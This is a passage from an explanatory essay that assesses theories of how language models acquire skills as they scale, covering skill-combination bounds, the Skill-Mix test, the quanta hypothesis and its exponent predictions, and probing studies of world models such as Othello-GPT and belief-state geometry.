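To handle combinations of skills, Arora and Goyal join the text pieces two at a time. A double piece contains k random pairs of skills, and the model fails on it if it fails on either half, which at most doubles the failure rate. So if a larger model has half the failure rate on single pieces, its guarantee for pairs of skills is the same as the smaller model's guarantee for single skills. In the example, a model that fails on 5% of pieces has a failure rate of at most 31% on at least 80% of pairs. Each tenfold increase in size and data therefore doubles the number of skills that a model can combine to a given standard.

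Many of these combinations must be new to the model, because a list of 10,000 skills gives roughly 10³² ways to choose eight in order, while Arora and Goyal's example of a large training set has 10¹³ tokens.

The theory depends heavily on the assumption that skills mix at random. If some skills occur only in chess commentary, a model could fail on all of them and still do well elsewhere. Arora and Goyal allow for separate clusters of text, such as science or finance, but say that their theory cannot predict how quickly the loss falls within each cluster.

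The theory is also hard to refute. Its guarantees are lower bounds, so a model that improves faster than expected is consistent with it. A model that improved too slowly would contradict it, but showing this requires knowing how many skills each piece of text requires and how much of the loss is excess. Nobody can calculate the excess from text alone.

### Testing combinations of skills

Three months after the theory appeared, Arora, Goyal and four colleagues published *Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023), a test the theory inspired. They listed 101 language skills and 100 topics, then asked chatbots to demonstrate k randomly chosen skills in a few sentences about a randomly chosen topic. One request was for two sentences about sewing that used a metaphor, a red herring and the logical inference modus ponens. GPT-4 graded the answers, and the score was the share of 100 combinations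 of skills and topic on which the best of three attempts got full marks.

| Model | 2 skills | 3 skills | 4 skills | 5 skills | 6 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2, 7 billion | 5% | 0% | 0% | – | – |
| LLaMA-2, 13 billion | 22% | 5% | 2% | – | – |
| LLaMA-2, 70 billion | 28% | 2% | 0% | – | – |
| GPT-4 | 94% | 68% | 52% | 36% | 29% |

The LLaMA-2 models are the relevant comparison because they share training data, whereas OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4's size. Yu and colleagues report that performance dropped off at two skills for the smallest model and at three for the two larger ones, and conclude that larger models in this family can combine more skills. But the 70-billion-parameter model did worse than the 13-billion one on three and four skills, though by only two or three answers in a hundred. The largest model came out ahead when LLaMA-2 graded the answers, but Yu and colleagues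 found that this grader was biased toward its own family.

The prediction that larger models combine more skills came before this test and could have failed, but it wasn't very risky. The models already existed, and the appendix to the theory paper had shown a chatbot combining four skills on request. Anyone who expected larger models to be better at most things would have made the same prediction.

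The more distinctive claim, that the number of skills doubles with each tenfold increase in scale, remained untested. The predicted rate applies when model size and training data both grow, but the LLaMA-2 models differ tenfold in size and were trained on the same amount of data. The theory also concerns answering questions about text like the training data, whereas in Skill-Mix, chatbots that have had further training have to write something unusual.

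Yu and colleagues also tested whether models become competent sooner at skills that occur often in training text, as the theory implies. If they do, removing common skills should make the test harder. They dropped the 17 most frequent skills and gave no credit for skills that an answer mentioned by name. With that grading applied to both lists, GPT-3.5's score on three skills fell from 10% on the full list to 4% on the shortened one. GPT-4's score fell from 24% to 12% on five skills but rose slightly on two, three and four. Only about 39% of random sets of five skills avoid all 17 common ones, so the 12% probably depends on about five successful answers.

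Skill-Mix provides better evidence that GPT-4 could handle new combinations. Yu and colleagues estimated how often the test's skills and topics occur in the RedPajama collection. If skills occur independently, at most about 7% of the five-skill combinations and 0.1% of the six-skill ones would appear in RedPajama. Even under the stricter rules, GPT-4 got full marks on 12% of the five-skill combinations and 8% of the six-skill ones, so it can't have found all of these combinations in text like RedPajama. The estimate uses RedPajama as a stand-in for GPT-4's secret training data, and the researchers checked independence only for pairs of skills.

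A stricter test would be to train a series of models, increasing both size and data tenfold each time, and to predict how many skills each model will combine before training it. Even a correct prediction would not show which skills the model would learn next. Arora and Goyal's guarantee covers most skills but doesn't identify which ones, and it gives little information about their order except that frequent skills tend to be learned sooner. The order in which skills are learned is the central prediction of Michaud and colleagues' theory of quanta.

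## Splitting the loss curve into separately learned skills

Michaud and colleagues showed that a network's average loss can fall along a smooth power law even if the network acquires each skill suddenly. This can happen when the network has a very long list of separate skills to learn and starts with the ones it will use most often.

### From a list of skills to a power law

These skills are the theory's quanta. Michaud and colleagues assume that the frequency of their use follows a power law, so the quantum at rank k matters for a share

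$$p_k = \frac{k^{-(\alpha+1)}}{\zeta(\alpha+1)}$$

of all tokens, where α is a positive constant and ζ(α+1) is the number that makes the shares add up to 1.

In the simplest version, every token depends on exactly one quantum. The loss on the token is b before the network has learned that quantum and a afterwards. A network that has learned the first n quanta pays the extra penalty, b − a, only on tokens that depend on a later one:

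$$L_n = a + (b-a)\sum_{k=n+1}^{\infty} p_k \;\approx\; a + \frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\,n^{-\alpha}$$

The excess loss after learning n quanta is therefore proportional to n^−α. For example, if α is 1, the first three quanta matter for 61%, 15% and 7% of tokens. A network with the first 10 quanta lacks the one it needs for 5.8% of tokens, and a network with the first 100 lacks it for 0.6%, so learning ten times as many quanta reduces the excess loss to about a tenth.

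If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, a network ten times as large can hold ten times as many quanta, so the exponent for parameters is also α. The exponent for data is smaller if the network needs a fixed number of examples to learn each quantum, because later quanta are rarer. When α is 1, the quantum at rank 100 is 100 times rarer than the one at rank 10, so the network needs 100 times as much text to learn ten times as many quanta. In general, n grows as the amount of data to the power 1/(α+1), and the exponent for data is α/(α+1). The exponent for training steps is the same if the time to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to its frequency.

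Language models have much smaller exponents. With α at 0.083, the value Michaud and colleagues measured for Pythia, the most useful quantum would matter for about 8% of tokens and the thousandth for about 0.004%. Learning the thousandth would change the average loss too little to notice. Even a network with a million quanta would lack the one it needed for about 30% of tokens, and halving its excess loss would take about 4,200 times as many quanta.

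### A task built out of separate skills

To test whether training can work this way, Michaud and colleagues built a task out of 500 subtasks. Each input starts with 500 control bits, exactly one of which is on and identifies the subtask, followed by 100 random bits. The network has to say whether the number of ones among three of the random bits is odd or even, and every subtask uses its own three bits. The researchers set α to 0.4, so the frequency of the kth most common subtask was proportional to k^−1.4.

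On each subtask, the loss stayed flat and then dropped sharply, while the average loss fell smoothly. The networks generally learned common subtasks first. Michaud and colleagues had built both the separate skills and the power law into the data, so the experiment can't show that ordinary text contains either. But it could have failed, since the networks might have improved on all the subtasks at once or in no particular order.

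The theory predicted the exponents less accurately. For training steps, it gives 0.4/1.4, or about 0.29, but the measured value was 0.45. Part of the gap arises because the time to learn a subtask was proportional to its frequency to the power −0.81 instead of −1. Correcting for this raises the predicted exponent only to about 0.35. The rest of the gap may arise because the list of subtasks is finite, so the loss has to fall faster than a power law as the network runs out of subtasks to learn.

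Michaud and colleagues report other mismatches when they varied α. The parameter exponent was lower than α when α was small and higher when α was large, and the data exponent was well above the prediction when α was small. They suspect this happened because they stopped training at the lowest average loss, before the networks had learned everything they could. When they also counted subtasks learned after that point, the number grew with the data at about the predicted rate. The errors are still sizeable for a task designed to satisfy the theory's assumptions.

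### Looking for quanta in Pythia

Real text has no control bits, so the researchers had to identify the quanta themselves. They first measured the loss of seven Pythia models on about 10 million tokens. They left out the largest model, which did not fit the trend, and the other six gave a parameter exponent of 0.083. If α is 0.083, a log-log plot of the quanta's frequency against their rank should have a slope of about −1.08.

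They then took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted correctly and confidently, leaving out those it could have copied from earlier in the text. For each token they computed the gradient, which measures how a small change to each parameter would affect the loss on that token. If two tokens have similar gradients, the model probably uses some of the same machinery to predict both. An algorithm grouped tokens with similar gradients, and many of the groups made sense. In one group, the model had to continue a numerical sequence. In most of the others, it had to predict the same token each time, though usually for a recognisable reason.

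Between ranks 100 and 1,000, group sizes fell off with a slope of about −1.24. Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result agrees with their prediction but would also agree with many others. Slopes from −1.04 to −1.44 correspond to α values from 0.04 to 0.44. Across that range, the share of excess loss removed by a tenfold increase in parameters goes from 9% to 64%.

The method also estimated too shallow a slope on the parity task, finding about −1.1 when the correct value was known to be −1.4. The Pythia estimate was already steeper than predicted, so correcting it for the same bias would move it further from the prediction.

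A slope in this region also has a simpler explanation. Word frequencies in ordinary text follow Zipf's law, a power law with a slope of about −1. Since most of the groups collect instances of a single token, someone might have predicted a slope close to −1 without the theory of quanta. By Mayo's standard this was not a severe test, because the theory could easily have passed it even if it were wrong.

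### Tokens that need several skills

In the simple version of the theory, the loss on every token takes one of two values, so the distribution of losses should have two peaks, but Pythia's does not. Losses near zero are by far the most common, and larger models reach them on more tokens, but most of the average loss comes from tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits. On a few tokens the loss drops at one particular model size, but more typically it improves at several sizes.

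Michaud and colleagues explain this with a distinction from genetics, where some traits depend on one gene and others on many. The loss on a "monogenic" token depends on one quantum and falls suddenly as networks get larger, while the loss on a "polygenic" token falls in smaller steps because it depends on several quanta, which networks acquire at different sizes. This is plausible, since predicting the next word of a physics lecture surely takes grammar as well as physics.

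Any falling loss curve can be approximated by enough small steps. A token counts as monogenic if its loss drops suddenly and polygenic if its loss falls gradually, so no curve counts against the theory unless someone has specified beforehand how many quanta the token needs. The sudden drops aren't reliable evidence either, because each Pythia model in the study was trained only once, and Michaud and colleagues admit that some of the drops could be noise.

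They said their riskiest assumption was probably that everything a network learns is discrete, and that treating learning as smooth might be simpler. In a 2026 essay on the quanta hypothesis, Michaud himself worried about "adding epicycles to the theory". Epicycles were the extra circles that ancient astronomers added to the planets' orbits to make their theory match their observations.

### Do the exponents match?

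The theory does make one prediction that needs no list of quanta. If the parameter exponent is α, the data exponent has to be α/(α+1), which is always smaller. Anyone can check this against published scaling laws:

| Scaling law | Parameter exponent | Data exponent implied by the theory | Data exponent measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.076 | 0.071 | 0.095 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, original fit | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
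| The same data, refitted by Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.348 | 0.258 | 0.366 |

In two of the three rows, the data exponent is larger than the parameter exponent, which the theory rules out. The exception is the original Chinchilla fit. Michaud and colleagues observed in 2023 that it was slightly closer to their prediction than to the rival idea of equal exponents, but after Besiroglu and colleagues corrected the fit in 2024, it was closer to equal exponents. Ten times as much text would reduce the data term by 45% under the theory's exponent and by 57% under the measured one.

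The Pythia results deviate from the prediction in the opposite direction. Pythia's parameter exponent of 0.083 implies an exponent of about 0.077 for training steps, but Michaud and colleagues measured between 0.037 and 0.06.

None of this quite refutes the theory, because the exponents are hard to measure. Kaplan and colleagues fitted their separate curves without a loss floor, and Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, found that leaving out the floor can make a fitted exponent less than half its correct value. Michaud and colleagues judged a wider collection of published exponents too messy to settle the matter.

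A defender could also drop the assumption that all quanta need the same number of parameters. If the quantum at rank k needs a number proportional to k^0.66, an α of 0.58 reproduces both exponents in the last row of the table. But the 0.66 is an extra constant chosen to fit those two exponents, and nobody has measured how many parameters a quantum needs.

### When text runs short

A newer test concerns how model size and data interact. In the Chinchilla equation they contribute separate terms, so extra text lowers the loss by the same amount for a small model as for a large one. The quanta theory instead implies that a small model with no capacity left can't learn more quanta from extra text, while a large model with spare capacity can.

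Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, tested this by training models of five sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on four amounts of text, from 100 to 400 million tokens. The models read the same text repeatedly, with the training settings tuned for each combination. The theory gives the exponents for the two extremes, where either parameters or text are unlimited, and a simple way of joining them is

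$$L = E + \left(\frac{A}{N} + \frac{B}{U^{1/(1+\alpha)}}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where N is the number of parameters, U is the number of different tokens in the training text, and A, B, E and α are fitted constants.

The benefit of extra text did grow with model size. Xu and colleagues fitted several equations to the results for 100, 200 and 300 million tokens and used them to predict the five results for 400 million. The typical error was 0.031 nats for the Chinchilla equation and 0.015 for the quanta equation, which has one fewer constant. This is the best quantitative result the theory has had on language, though the predictions were for only a third more text than the largest amount used in the fit.

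Xu and colleagues did better still with an equation they call SoftQ, which adds a constant ρ for how sharply the limit on parameters gives way to the limit on text:

$$L = E + \left(\frac{A}{N^{\rho}} + \frac{B}{U^{\rho/(1+\alpha)}}\right)^{\alpha/\rho}$$

Its typical error was 0.006. The theory doesn't supply a value for ρ. Size and data can also interact in equations that don't involve quanta. With ρ set to 1 + α, SoftQ has the same form, apart from the loss floor, as an equation that Kaplan and colleagues used in 2020 without assuming a list of skills. SoftQ's fitted floor is only 0.306, against 1.82 in the corrected Chinchilla equation. The two studies used different text, but a gap that large suggests SoftQ's constants describe this range of models better than they describe language.

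Other researchers have begun to build on the theory. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), for example, adapts it to argue that networks able to express more kinds of computation should scale more efficiently.

### The same power law without quanta

A smooth power law can arise without any sudden learning. Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan derived one by treating a network as something that approximates a smooth function. Suppose the data vary in d independent ways. A network with N parameters can divide this d-dimensional space into about N regions, each with a width proportional to N^(−1/d), and fit a flat surface in each. The error of a flat fit to a smooth curve grows as the square of the width, and the loss grows as the square of the error, so the loss is proportional to N^(−4/d). An exponent of 0.076 would mean that text has about 53 dimensions.

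Ari Brill derived both pictures from one model of data based on percolation theory, which studies how random connections form clusters. In one regime, the data fall into many separate clusters whose sizes follow a power law, much like quanta. In the other, a single large cluster dominates, and learning amounts to approximating a smooth function on it. The loss follows a power law in both regimes, so you can't tell them apart from the total loss alone.

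The loss may follow a power law even when the training data doesn't. Barkeshli and colleagues trained small transformers to predict the next point in random walks on a network of about 8,000 points joined by 50,000 randomly placed links. No point or link was much more common than the rest. The loss still followed power laws, with exponents of about 1.03 for parameters and 0.75 for data. These fitted much better than exponential curves, the only alternative the researchers tested. So a power law in the loss is poor evidence for a power law in how often a model uses its skills.

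They also trained transformers on real text and on progressively simpler imitations of it, produced by small language models and by a table of word pairs. The parameter exponent changed steadily as the text became simpler, while the data exponent stayed at about 0.5. Under the quanta theory, the two exponents should change together.

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, went further and predicted the data exponent from measurements of the text. Their argument starts from how far back a model can usefully look. The correlation between two tokens n positions apart weakens roughly as n^−β. In a sample of P tokens, random noise in that correlation is proportional to P^−1/2, so the model can detect correlations only up to a distance proportional to P^(1/(2β)). Seeing further back makes the next token easier to predict,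 and the remaining uncertainty approaches its floor as n^−γ. Putting these together gives

$$L(P) - L_\infty \propto P^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}$$

If β were 1 and γ were 0.3, ten times as much text would let the model use context from about three times as far back and would reduce the excess loss by 29%.

Cagnetta and colleagues measured β and γ for a collection of simple stories and a collection of Wikipedia articles. They report that the predicted exponents closely matched the loss curves of two kinds of transformer, with no constants adjusted to fit. This was a much riskier prediction than the slope of −1.08, though it wasn't entirely independent of the networks, because the researchers estimated γ from the losses of trained models. Both collections are also small by current standards. But Simon and colleagues had called calculating such exponents a decisive test for theories of scaling, and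 an account that doesn't involve skills has now passed a version of that test.

The quanta theory could still be true, because a model might extend its reach by acquiring one skill after another. But the shape of the total loss can't distinguish the quanta theory from the alternative, so its supporters need evidence about individual skills.

### Predicting later skills from the first

Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, provided some of that evidence for the parity task. They replaced the network with a much simpler model in which the skills are already built in and training only has to turn each one up to full strength. The strength of a skill is the product of two parameters, which stand for the two layers of a network. When both are close to zero, each grows slowly because its growth depends on the size of the other. The product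 therefore creeps up, accelerates and levels off:

$$\frac{R_k(T)}{S} = \frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{S}{R_k(0)} - 1\right)e^{-2\eta\, p_k B^2 S\,T}}$$

Here R_k(T) is the strength of skill k after training time T, S is full strength, η is the learning rate and p_k is the skill's frequency. The constant B² accounts for the extra time a real network takes because it first has to discover each skill. Nam and colleagues set B² to 1/22 by fitting the formula to a network with only one skill to learn.

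They then used the same constant for networks that had to learn five skills, with α at 0.6. According to the formula, the time a skill takes to learn is inversely proportional to its frequency, so the second skill should take about 3 times as long as the first and the fifth about 13 times as long. The skills began to appear at about the predicted times. Similar forecasts worked for the amount of data, using an estimated 800 examples per skill, and roughly for network size, using four hidden neurons per skill. A small transformer also learned its skills at times that followed the predicted power law.

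The predictions were less accurate in their details. The networks took longer than predicted to perfect a skill once it had begun to appear, and the results for network size varied a lot between runs because some networks learned a rare skill in place of a common one. Even so, this is a better test of the theory than anything in the Pythia study, because the constants came from a separate experiment and the skills could have appeared in a different order or at different intervals.

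It worked because the researchers had chosen the skills and so knew how often each one occurred. Nobody has a list of the skills involved in predicting real text, or of their frequencies. Michaud and colleagues suggest that one could forecast a capability by estimating how often it would help to predict the training text, but they don't show how to estimate this for a skill that no model has yet.

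The formula also suggests that a skill strengthens gradually, so "learned or not" is a simplification. A skill that starts at 0.1% of full strength takes about 40% as long to reach 5% as it does to reach 95%. Someone who could measure its strength directly would see it developing long before it had much effect on the model's answers.

### Skills that depend on other skills

The skills in these parity tasks are unrelated, unlike those involved in language. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) criticises the quanta theory for usually treating skills as independent, and adds that the groups researchers find after training often don't correspond to interpretable skills.

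Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, try to fix the first problem. In their version, the next skill a network learns is the one with the highest ratio of frequency to difficulty, and difficulty depends on the skills it has already learned. For example, a network that has to compute x⁸ may do better to learn squaring first and then apply it three times.

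They tested this on parity tasks in which one result feeds into another. In the simplest case, the answer is 0 if two parities are both 1, and 1 otherwise. A network that has learned only the second parity can compute the answer whenever that parity is 0. When it is 1, the answer depends on the parity the network hasn't learned, so it can only guess, which gives a loss of one bit. Its average loss should therefore be half a bit. In the run they show, the loss on one such task levelled off near that value, then fell sharply when the network learned the other parity.

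When the tasks that combined several parities were only slightly more common than the simpler tasks they built on, networks learned the simpler ones first. When the combined tasks were five times as common, networks learned most of them before the simpler ones, apparently by a more direct route. A theory based on frequency alone would predict the second result but not the first.

For their version of the scaling law, the fitted parameter exponents were within 6% of the predictions. The data exponents were off by 10% to 27%, and these errors depended on which part of the curve the researchers chose to fit.

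Minniti and colleagues also studied a small transformer that learned to write numbers in words, so that 346 becomes "three hundred forty six". They extracted 13 candidate skills from its checkpoints. In a separate, finer breakdown into 22 skills, those learned later tended to be rarer. They also wrote a program for the task, built a network around the program's steps, and trained an ordinary transformer to imitate that network's internal signals as well as give the right answers. This training raised its accuracy from 84.9% to 94.7%. The result shows that the right intermediate steps help a transformer learn, though a transformer without this guidance may not learn those steps as separate units. Minniti and colleagues have not yet tried their method on ordinary text.

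### Finding hidden jumps in a finished run

*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) introduces a method for breaking down the smooth loss curves of polygenic tokens, which depend on several skills. The network may acquire each skill by moving its parameters in a different direction, so the method, Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation (POLCA), estimates how much each direction contributed to the fall in a token's loss.

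The procedure begins with a set of checkpoints. At regular intervals, the researchers look for the direction in which the loss curves most sharply as the parameters change, and add it to a list if it differs from those already there. For each token and each direction, they then estimate how much of the change in loss between two checkpoints came from movement in that direction:

$$\text{change in loss} \approx (\text{slope of the token's loss along } b)\times(\text{distance moved along } b) + \text{a correction for curvature}$$

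where b is the direction. Adding up these changes over training gives every token a separate loss curve for each direction. A token's total loss might hardly move while one of these curves drops and another rises. Finally, an algorithm groups tokens whose curves for the same direction have similar shapes, and the researchers examine each group to see what its tokens have in common.

The first test used a transformer with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves largely separated the digits of the answer by position, because the network learned some positions much earlier than others. It did not separate out carrying (adding the 1 left over from the previous column), since only 51% of the tokens in the best group involved a carry. POLCA found one direction that picked out a digit position and another that picked out carrying,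 and in its purest group 97% of the tokens involved a carry. About 36% of POLCA's groups, but none of the groups based on ordinary loss, also showed a jump after step 1,000, when the average loss had levelled off.

The 97% is the best result from many groups, and a method that makes more groups has more chances to produce a pure one. For each direction, the researchers also discarded every token whose loss rose, on average almost half the tokens, which favours curves that look like learning. Still, they knew about carrying beforehand and had labelled it independently of the loss curves, so the method recovered a real skill.

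The evidence from English is harder to judge. Kangaslahti and colleagues trained a 40-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and kept 26 directions. For 22 of them, at least one group had a simple grammatical description, such as tokens that follow a comma. But the researchers chose the final labels after looking at the groups, and English grammar offers so many possible descriptions that some would fit by chance. Some groups also changed in opposite ways, with one improving along a direction while the other got worse. This is hard to reconcile with a theory in which networks simply add one skill after another.

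Jesse Hoogland and colleagues looked for stages in the network as a whole, using the local learning coefficient, λ, which measures how much the parameters can change without making the loss worse. At a minimum, the volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss is within a small amount ε of the current value shrinks roughly as ε^λ as ε decreases. A low λ means that a great many settings do almost equally well, so the network is in effect simpler than its number of parameters suggests.

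They estimated λ at many checkpoints of a small two-layer language model and divided training at the points where the estimate levelled off or changed direction. The resulting stages matched changes in what the model could do. It first learned which tokens commonly follow which, then learned longer phrases, and then formed the parts of the induction circuit. Most of these divisions were hard to see in the loss curve alone.

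Both methods describe a run after it has finished. POLCA takes its directions from checkpoints throughout training and groups tokens by their complete histories. Hoogland and colleagues needed later values of λ to identify an earlier one as a turning point, and they looked for abilities that other researchers had already described.

Researchers could use either method to make a forecast about a second training run. They could publish the carrying direction and the list of carrying tokens from one seed, then predict when the loss on those tokens will fall along the matching direction in a new seed. They would need to fix a rule for matching directions between networks beforehand, since two seeds can store the same skill in different parameters. They should also train some networks on sums that never involve a carry. If the method still detects a carrying jump in those runs, it is picking up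 patterns unrelated to carrying.

A forecast based on the local learning coefficient, λ, would have to use only the values available so far. A researcher might predict that once λ has stayed level for 500 steps, a named ability will appear within the next 2,000, and then compare the result with a guess based on the average step at which the ability appeared in earlier runs. Kangaslahti and colleagues note that POLCA needs frequent checkpoints and heavy computation, which limits it to small models for now. Forecasters could start with small models, where they can do enough runs to measure how often their predictions are wrong.

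## Probing trained models for an internal model of the world

Researchers test the world-model explanation by using probes to examine the network itself, since the total loss isn't enough to determine which theory of learning is right.

### How a probe works

As a transformer reads, it keeps a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Every layer adds something to these numbers, and the model computes its prediction from the final version. The simplest kind of probe, a linear probe, reads the numbers at one layer:

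$$\text{probabilities of the possible answers} = \text{softmax}(Wx)$$

Here x is the list of numbers, W is a table of weights, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. Researchers fit W on examples with known answers, without changing the model, and test the probe on other examples.

A probe can predict a fact from a model's activations even if the model never worked out that fact. Nanda's *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* describes an extreme case in which a very powerful probe reads the moves from the activations and calculates the board itself. Even an untrained network passes on some information about its input. Researchers therefore run the same probe on an untrained network, or shuffle the answers so that they no longer match the inputs, and check that the probe does much worse. Using a linear probe also helps because it can do little calculation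 of its own.

These controls can't show that the model uses the information, which might be a by-product of some other calculation. To test whether the model uses it, researchers edit the activations until the probe's output indicates a different situation, then check whether the model's next prediction fits that situation. A changed prediction isn't enough evidence by itself, because any large edit will disrupt the model.

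### Othello-GPT

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) carried out both steps on a small transformer called Othello-GPT. In Othello, two players place discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps at least one opposing disc in a line between the new disc and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. The network was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was given only as a list of moves, and the vocabulary had one token for each of the 60 squares that are empty at the start. The training data included neither the rules nor a description of the board.

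On new games, the trained network's top choice of move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. Li and colleagues also trained a network on games that left out one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was still 0.02%, so it can't have been relying on memorized games.

They then trained probes to say whether each square was empty, black or white. These are the error rates at the best layer:

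| Probe | Untrained network | Trained on human championship games | Trained on random games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

Answering "empty" for every square gives an error rate of about 47%. The nonlinear probe had one extra layer, so it could do some calculation of its own, but it did poorly on the untrained network, which shows that it couldn't work out the board from just any activations.

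For the editing test, Li and colleagues chose a square, decided what it should contain, and adjusted the activations x step by step:

$$x \leftarrow x - \alpha\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x}\,\text{loss}\big(\text{probe}(x),\ \text{altered board}\big)$$

where α is the step size. They compared the network's top choices with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both illegal moves it included and legal moves it missed. Without the edit, there were 2.68 errors per position on average, and with it 0.12. On 1,000 positions that legal play can never reach, the edit reduced the errors from 2.59 to 0.06. No game in the training data could have supplied the right moves for those positions, so this is strong evidence that the network works out moves from something like a board.

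Earlier work on chess had already suggested that such networks track the board, and Li and colleagues did not say in advance how accurate a probe should be. But the world-model explanation implied that the edits would work, and they could have failed. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, found similar results in seven language models trained on Othello, recovering the board with up to 99% accuracy.

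### Mine and yours

The poor results of the linear probes conflicted with many interpretability researchers' expectation that networks store each feature as a direction in the space of activations. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the probes had been trained to predict the wrong property, the colour of each disc. The network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, and its colour follows from that and from whose turn it is.

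Suppose the network stores m = +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and t = +1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. A disc is then black when m × t = +1. A linear probe can't recover the colour because it can only add m and t, whereas a nonlinear probe can recover it by multiplying them.

A linear probe that Nanda and colleagues trained to distinguish "mine" from "yours" reached 99.6% accuracy on the same network, whereas linear probes for black and white never exceeded 75%. They could also edit the network's representation of the board by adding the direction for "mine" or "yours" to the activations. This left 0.10 errors per position, about as few as the more elaborate method of Li and colleagues. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), a separate study, also found that linear edits changed the predicted moves, though only at certain layers.

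Nanda reports that Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher, had pre-registered the prediction that the nonlinear probe was doing calculations on an underlying linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, who worked on both papers, had expected a nonlinear one. Nanda learned of their discussion only afterwards, so his account is second-hand. He says that he had also leaned towards a linear representation of simpler features, but that the success of the original edits had counted somewhat against it.

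This is better than an after-the-fact explanation because two informed people expected different results. But the prediction, as Nanda reports it, didn't name the features. Nanda found "mine" and "yours" by examining individual neurons and noticing that some responded on every other move. If that had failed, someone who believed in linear representations could have tried other features. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg remark that what counts as a natural feature may be "in the eye of the beholder".

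### Deriving the shape of internal states

Computational mechanics, a branch of physics that studies the limits of prediction, offers a way to choose which features to look for before examining the model. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) applied it to transformers trained on hidden Markov processes. A hidden Markov process moves between states with fixed probabilities and emits a token at each step, and an observer sees the tokens but not the states.

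One of their examples emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats. The hidden state is which of the three comes next. An observer who starts watching at an unknown point gives each state a probability of 1/3. Suppose she sees a 1. If a 1 was due, she was certain to see it, and if a random bit was due, she had a 50% chance. The first possibility is therefore twice as likely, so she now gives "random bit next" a probability of 2/3 and "0 next" a probability of 1/3. Continuing in this way gives:

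| Tokens seen | 0 is next | 1 is next | Random bit is next | Probability that the next token is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The middle three columns are the observer's belief state. In general, if η is the current belief state and the next token is x, the new belief state is

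$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\,\mathbf{1}}$$

where the entries of T⁽ˣ⁾ give the probability of emitting x while moving from one hidden state to another, and **1** is a column of ones, so that the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Each belief state is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one hidden state. This process has only seven possible points: the centre, the three corners and three points on the edges. Anyone who knows the process can plot them before training a network.

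The next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1 when no tokens have been seen, after the sequence 1, 0 and after the sequence 0, 1. A model that predicted only the next token could treat these cases alike, but its later predictions would be worse. After 0, 1, for example, the token after next is certain to be 0, which isn't true in the other two cases. The theory therefore implies that an ideal predictor distinguishes them. It also makes Sutskever's claim about understanding the reality behind a text more precise, by specifying that a model has to represent how the process works and keep inferring its current state.

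### Finding the fractal

Shai and colleagues tested the theory on a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and emits three different tokens. Each token moves the belief state by its own rule. Applying the three rules repeatedly, in every possible order, produces infinitely many points, which form a fractal inside the triangle. After training a transformer on the process, they looked for a linear map from the 64 numbers in its final residual stream to the belief states. The mapped activations formed a very similar fractal.

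The pattern became clearer during training and still appeared when the researchers fitted the map on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled which belief state went with which input, all the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the method doesn't produce a fractal from just any set of activations.

The fractal is less informative than it seems, because for Mess3 the belief state and the next-token probabilities are linear functions of each other. A network that predicts the next token accurately must therefore contain the information in the fractal, at least in a distorted form, even if it doesn't track hidden states.

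A harder process avoids this problem. It emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match, and repeats. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same probabilities for the next token. Distances between the network's internal representations of these states closely matched the theoretical distances (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), but matched differences in next-token probabilities much less well (R² = 0.31). The comparison somewhat favours the theory, because the researchers had fitted the representations to the belief states. But the fit couldn't have separated states with the same next-token probabilities if the network had discarded the difference between them.

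The theory predicted the shape. The shape follows from the process, and the supporting theorem dates from 2001, so nobody could have adjusted the prediction to suit the network. The theory was less specific about where and how the shape would appear. In *Adam Shai and Paul Riechers on Computational Mechanics* (Filan, 2024), an interview with Daniel Filan, Shai said that the theory doesn't explain why the representation is linear, and Riechers had expected it to be at least stretched. Somebody has also built a transformer by hand that solves the harder process without a linear representation.

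For that process, the researchers found the geometry only when they combined the activations of all layers. Shai said that they hadn't been looking for this but that the theory explained it in hindsight, because the last layer needs only the next-token probabilities and can drop other distinctions. That explanation is reasonable, but combining layers also gives the linear map more inputs. So the theory predicted the shape in advance, but the researchers discovered that its representation was linear and explained its spread across layers only after seeing it.

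### Later tests of the theory

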